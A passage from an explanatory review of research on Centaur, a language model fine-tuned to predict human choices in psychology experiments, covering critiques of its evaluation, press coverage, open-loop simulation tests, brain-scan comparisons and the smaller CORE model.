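Orr and colleagues wondered whether 500 million parameters might be enough. They also argue that Centaur's success is unsurprising because the model is so much larger than its data. They compare 70 billion parameters of 16 bits each with 10 million choices of at most 5 bits each, and arrive at "14M x more model than data".

The arithmetic is wrong. Seventy billion is 7,000 times 10 million, and 16 bits is 3.2 times 5 bits, so the ratio is about 22,000. The figure of 14 million seems to come from comparing how many values 16 bits and 5 bits can represent (65,536 and 32) instead of the number of bits.

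More importantly, Binz's team trained only the adapters, which have about 100 million parameters, or 0.15% of that total. That is roughly ten parameters for each choice and, measured in bits, about 30 times the data. This is still enough capacity to memorize a lot, so the argument still applies, but only a test on new data can show whether memorizing happened. Results from Oh and Gobet suggest that extra capacity does no harm. When they made the adapters of their 0.6-billion-parameter model four times as large, its error on new participants fell from 0.528 to 0.513, whereas overfitting would probably have raised it.

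### Whether the cognitive models had a fair chance

Most of these arguments use the cognitive models as the benchmark, but the comparison put those models at a disadvantage. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* that psychologists usually fit such a model to one person and test it on that person's remaining trials. Binz's team instead used one set of parameters for everyone.

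This can make a large difference. Suppose half the participants repeat their last choice 90% of the time and the other half switch 90% of the time. A model with one setting for everybody predicts a 50% chance of repeating and scores 0.69, the same as guessing. A model that uses each person's past choices can identify their group after a few trials, and its score approaches 0.33. The first model would also score 0.33 if it had a separate setting for each person, so the gap between the two models has nothing to do with understanding the task.

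Cognitive models can't be fitted to a new person before a session starts, because there is no data from that person yet. By halfway through there is some, and refitting the models as the session goes on would put them on equal terms with Centaur.

Centaur's lead might then disappear in some tasks. A separate project by Milena Rmus, Schulz and others covered four areas, including planning and working memory. They had language models write small cognitive models as code and fitted these to data from held-out participants. According to Oh and Gobet, the resulting models matched or beat Centaur.

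### The coverage of 2026

Liu and Ding's article brought Centaur back into the news, but the coverage often distorted their study. Live Science reported that they had added the instruction "Please choose option A" to multiple-choice questions and that Centaur kept choosing the correct answers. That phrase does not appear in their article, where the instruction is to output J. They measured how well Centaur predicted what participants had pressed, right or wrong, not how often it chose the correct answer. Readers would have thought Centaur was taking a test and ignoring the question, when its task was to predict other people's answers.

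The Live Science headline also called Centaur "really good at memorizing patterns", which blurs the difference between memorizing particular data and learning a habit that new people share. The article said that Liu and Ding had not addressed Centaur's success with held-out participants, but Ding's exam comparison in the same article does address it. The article's 64% figure measures how often Centaur, in the place of a participant, correctly guessed other people's moves, not how well it predicts participants.

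Neuroscience News likewise reported that Centaur had "merely learned answer patterns". The Brighter Side of News' *New study challenges claim that AI can think like a human* was more careful and described the conditions Liu and Ding actually used.

Chris Burr, a researcher at the Alan Turing Institute in London, told Live Science that the broader program "is not refuted", since Liu and Ding tested only four tasks and Centaur did best with the text intact. But he said Liu and Ding had done enough "to shift the burden of proof". Live Science contacted Binz's team and received no reply before publication. Binz did answer questions from Oh and Gobet about how his team had evaluated Centaur.

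## Tests of Centaur as a stand-in for human participants

Most of the tests so far measured how well Centaur predicts a real person's next choice. Binz and colleagues also propose that researchers could run a planned experiment on Centaur before running it on people, to find the design with the largest effect or to estimate how many participants they will need. This requires open-loop simulation, in which Centaur generates each choice from a transcript of its own earlier choices and their outcomes instead of a person's.

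### Following a person and acting alone

In a reversal learning task, one slot machine pays off 80% of the time and another 20%, and halfway through the odds swap without warning. A player might press the better machine for 55 trials, realize that it now pays less often, and press the other one for the remaining 45. The repetition rule, which always assigns a 90% probability to repeating the last choice, predicts this player very well. Its average error after the first trial is 0.13, because it gets only the switch wrong and on the next trial predicts that the player will stay with the new machine.

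If the same rule makes choices by itself, its behavior does not change at the reversal, because it ignores winnings. It stays on one machine for about ten trials on average, switches at random, and earns no more than choosing by coin flip would. Namazova and colleagues take this kind of example from a 2017 article by Stefano Palminteri and others. Binz's team cites the same article and agrees that open-loop simulation is arguably "a much stronger test" than prediction.

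Centaur uses much more than the last choice, but it could have a milder form of the problem. When it predicts a person's choices, the person's real choice replaces any bad guess before the next trial, but when it simulates a session on its own, an odd choice stays in the transcript. If Centaur has learned that people tend to repeat themselves, it may then repeat the odd choice, and the session can drift away from anything a person would do.

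### The Nature paper's simulations

Binz and colleagues ran Centaur on its own on three tasks. In the horizon task, the experimenter dictates the first four choices between two slot machines, and the player then makes either one or six free choices. Centaur earned 54.12 points on average and people earned 52.78. An equivalence test supported the claim that the two averages differ by less than 3 points (P = 0.02). That margin is generous, because the standard deviation was about 2.9 points in both groups and a 3-point difference would therefore conventionally count as a large effect.

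The team also estimated each player's information bonus, the extra value a player gives to the machine they know less about. Centaur's was similar to people's, whereas many language models show no such bonus.

The two-step task separates two ways of learning. Players choose between two spaceships, each of which usually flies to one planet but sometimes goes to the other. After finding treasure on one of these rare trips, a player who repeats rewarded choices will take the same ship again, while one who plans ahead will take the other ship, because it usually goes to that planet. Some people do the first, some the second, and some a mixture. Centaur's simulated sessions showed the same range, with two peaks in the distribution as in the human data. The main text shows this match in a chart, without a statistical test.

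In the third task, the social prediction game, Centaur correctly predicted human players' moves 64% of the time and artificial players' moves 35% of the time. People also had trouble predicting the artificial players, whose moves were generated by an equation.

Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur on CogBench, a set of seven psychology experiments for language models that yields ten measures of behavior. They report that fine-tuning made Centaur's behavior more like people's on all ten, but only five of the changes were statistically significant. The change in directed exploration, the tendency to seek out the less familiar option, was not significant (p = 0.3).

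### Reversals, horizons and card sorting

Namazova's group, led by Sebastian Musslick at Osnabrück University, tested Centaur as a "participant simulator". Their title, *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, refers to the program that predicts protein structures. Biologists find AlphaFold useful even though it does not model how proteins fold. Namazova and colleagues would likewise accept a useful black box in psychology, so their criticism depends only on whether Centaur acts like a person, not on the dispute over mechanism.

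They began with reversal learning, swapping the two machines' 80% and 20% odds at trial 50. Psych-101 contains a similar task with several reversals. Centaur predicted choices in this task better than Llama did, but when it played alone, in 32 runs, it adapted only weakly to the swap, and less convincingly than Llama. In some runs it settled on the first machine and pressed it to the end. In others it pressed each machine about half the time, as if at random.

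There were no people in this comparison. A small learning model produced both the choices that Centaur had to predict and the curve against which the researchers judged its play. After each trial, the model updates its estimate $V$ of the chosen machine's value:

$$V \leftarrow V + \alpha\,(r - V)$$

Here $r$ is the reward and $\alpha$, the learning rate, was 0.5. Models of this kind describe human learning fairly well, but a person might switch machines sooner or later than this one, so a moderate mismatch with its curve would be weak evidence that Centaur differs from people. The runs in which Centaur never left the first machine are stronger evidence, because a typical person would give up on a machine that had started to lose four times out of five. Namazova and colleagues do not say how many of the 32 runs went this way.

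Llama's better result doesn't show that training on human choices made Centaur less able to adapt. The group tested the Instruct version of Llama, which Meta had trained further to follow instructions, while Binz's team built Centaur from the version without that training. Llama may have done better because an instruction to win as many points as possible had more effect on the Instruct model.

Human data for the horizon task came from the 31 participants in the original experiment. In games with six free choices, people explore at first, so they choose the better machine less often on their first free choice than in games with only one. They then choose it more often as the game goes on. Centaur predicted the participants' choices about as well as a learning model fitted to this task. When it played alone, it did not show this difference between short and long games, and it did not improve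 as much as people did during the long ones.

This result and the Nature paper's can both be right, because the two groups measured different things. Suppose people choose the better machine 60% of the time at first and improve steadily to 85% by the sixth choice. A model that chooses it 72.5% of the time throughout would earn the same on average without exploring first and exploiting later. The information bonus doesn't show whether a model follows that pattern either, because a player could favor the unfamiliar machine equally in short and long games. For a stand-in, however, how choices change during a game matters more than the total reward, since psychologists designed the task to find out whether people explore more when they have time to use what they learn.

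The third test was the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, which was not in Psych-101. Participants match cards by color, shape or number and have to work out from feedback which rule applies. The rule changes from time to time. People sometimes stick with an old rule after it has stopped working (a perseveration error) or abandon one that still works (a set-loss error). Centaur made far more of both errors than people did, and a model with four parameters predicted people better than Centaur did and behaved more like them.

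That small model had an advantage because the researchers fitted it to 80% of the 375 students in the dataset and evaluated it on the rest, whereas Centaur had not been trained on the test. This makes the comparison uneven, but a researcher trying out a new experiment also has no data from it yet.

Namazova and colleagues thank Binz for "valuable feedback on using and evaluating Centaur". His feedback makes it less likely that their poor results came from running the model incorrectly, though it doesn't mean he agrees with their conclusions.

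Other researchers have been more optimistic. *Toward an automated science of the mind* (2026) describes data generated by models like Centaur as "often difficult to distinguish from human behavior", but calls for constant checks against new human data. The horizon task shows why these checks matter. A researcher who tried it only on Centaur would have found no horizon effect and might have dropped a design that works with people.

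### General-purpose models on the two-step task

Antonio Lieto of the University of Salerno and four colleagues asked whether Centaur's success requires training on human choices. In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, they gave five general-purpose language models the rules of the two-step task and a file describing its rewards, and estimated the probability each model gave to 300 human decisions. The best model, Llama 4 Maverick, had an error of 0.54, and the worst, DeepSeek-R1, had an error of 0.58. Centaur's error had been 0.51 on the magic-carpet version of the task.

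Centaur's lead over the other four models was statistically significant, but its lead over Llama 4 Maverick was not (p = 0.095). Lieto's group concludes that general-purpose models can come close to Centaur without its special training.

The experiment does not support this. The file included what each option would pay on the current trial, which no participant could know before choosing. When the researchers removed this information, the error rose to 0.669 for Llama 4 Maverick and 0.688 for GPT-5.1, almost as bad as guessing (0.693). The scores are also not strictly comparable, as the researchers acknowledge. They could not read the models' probabilities directly, so they estimated them by asking for each decision 150 times and counting the answers. With only 300 decisions, a nonsignificant difference is weak evidence that two models are equally good.

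The paper's main argument does not depend on this experiment. Lieto's group calls it an "ascription fallacy" to conclude from a system's humanlike output that it works as a human mind does. They are right that this inference is invalid, for the reason Bowers gave with his two clocks.

They also try to measure how humanlike Centaur is, and give it 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1:

$$0.5 \times 0.17 + 0.25 \times 0.37 + 0.25 \times 0.96 \approx 0.42$$

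The first term measures mechanisms that psychologists believe people use in the two-step task, such as planning and a limited memory. The second measures the range of abilities, and the third measures how well the model matches human performance. Because mechanisms count for half, Centaur could not have scored above 0.59 even with full marks on the other two terms. The score mostly reflects the group's view that mechanism matters most.

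On performance, however, they gave Centaur full marks for reproducing human patterns of error. They relied on the Nature paper's open-loop simulation and did not repeat it. So even these critics accept that Centaur behaves like people when it plays the two-step task alone.

### Brain scans

Binz and colleagues also used Centaur's internal activity to predict brain scans of 94 people, taken while each made 300 choices in the two-step task. They fitted regressions to two blocks of scans and tested them on a third. Centaur predicted the scans better than Llama did at every layer they compared, and its correlation with the scans peaked at about 0.37.

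The predictions were most accurate in the left motor cortex, which controls the right hand, the hand participants used to press the keys. Binz and colleagues acknowledge that Centaur's skill at predicting choices may explain this. A model that contains information about which key a person is about to press can predict some of the brain activity involved in pressing it. But Centaur also did better than Llama in the accumbens and the medial prefrontal cortex, where the original study had found reward-related signals, so key presses probably do not account for the whole advantage.

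The team's other analysis, of people reading sentences, found that correlation improved by an average of only 0.007 (95% confidence interval 0.0002 to 0.013). Its main purpose was to check that training on psychology experiments had not made the model worse at predicting brain activity in an unrelated task. The result suggests that it had not, but provides little evidence that Centaur became more like a brain.

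Lieto's group tried to show that high correlations with brain scans are easy to get. They asked general-purpose models to write down activity levels for 14 brain regions at each decision, and the answers correlated with real scans at 0.86 to 0.93. These figures aren't comparable to Centaur's 0.37 because the two studies measured different things. In the Nature study, the model had to predict how activity in one region changed over the session. Lieto's group compared the pattern across regions at a single moment, after giving the models an example of such a pattern. If some regions are always more active than others in this task, a model could score well by copying the example every time. Lieto's group concedes that this may explain part of the agreement. The result is a good reason to distrust the comparison across regions, but not the measure used in the Nature study.

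### A larger dataset and a much smaller model

In July 2025, Binz announced that the group would make its dataset five times larger. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) introduced the resulting dataset, Psych-201, which has 208,021 participants, about 3.5 times as many as Psych-101, and 25.9 million responses, about 2.4 times as many. The team tested Centaur again on tasks from the new collection that it had not trained on, and it predicted responses better than plain Llama did (effect size 0.28). But this was another test of prediction, with people's real choices in the transcript.

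The same study gives reason to be cautious about simulating a particular kind of person by describing them in the prompt, as researchers often do. Adding participants' age, gender, nationality, education and other details to the transcripts hardly changed predictions of individual choices. Llama 3.1 70B, the model underneath Centaur, benefited most, with an effect size of just 0.02.

In October 2026, the group published a model of a different kind. Binz and Schulz (2026), in *A small cognitive core explains human behavior at scale*, describe CORE, which has 452,608 parameters and is about 150,000 times smaller than Centaur. It learned only from psychology experiments. Its design consists of six layers of memory, each of which follows the same rule:

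$$\mathbf{H}_t = \mathbf{H}_{t-1}\,\mathrm{diag}(\boldsymbol{\alpha}_t) + \mathrm{diag}(\boldsymbol{\beta}_t)\,\mathbf{v}_t\mathbf{k}_t^{\top}$$

In CORE, $\mathbf{H}$ is the memory, $\boldsymbol{\alpha}$ sets how much of it is kept from one step to the next, and $\boldsymbol{\beta}$ is the learning rate. The vector $\mathbf{k}$ is a cue for retrieving the memory. CORE learns from $\mathbf{v}$, the difference between what arrived and what the memory predicted.

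On new participants, CORE's average error was 0.44 per choice and Centaur's was 0.65, and CORE did better in 47 of 62 studies. CORE had an advantage in this comparison because it had trained on other participants from all 62 studies, while Centaur had not trained on some of them, including the three-armed bandit.

Binz and Schulz write that predicting choices well is "necessary but not sufficient" for a model of cognition, which is close to what Namazova and colleagues had argued. They ran CORE alone on 47 experiments and checked whether it showed the effects the original studies reported.

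| Area | Effects reproduced |
|---|---|
| Exploration | 11 of 11 |
| Learning from rewards | 10 of 11 |
| Risky choices and choices over time | 9 of 13 |
| Planning | 4 of 6 |
| Learning functions and categories | 9 of 14 |
| Language and social judgment | 7 of 12 |
| Total | 50 of 67 |

*Results of CORE's open-loop simulations, from Binz and Schulz.*

This test is much broader than the three simulations in the Nature paper. It is also fairly lenient, because an effect counted as reproduced if it was statistically significant in the right direction, whatever its size. Researchers also need the effect size to work out how many participants to recruit.

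In one control experiment, Binz and Schulz trained a version of CORE with a single layer of memory. Its error in predicting new participants was about 0.60, still lower than Centaur's, but when it ran alone it reproduced only 22 of the 67 effects. It still showed simple preferences but lost most of the effects that require learning during the experiment. A model can therefore predict people better than Centaur does across dozens of studies and still be a poor substitute for them.

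The paper gives no such score for Centaur. The group also does not appear to have published a reply to Namazova or Lieto, or to have rerun Centaur on the reversal and card-sorting tasks where it did badly.
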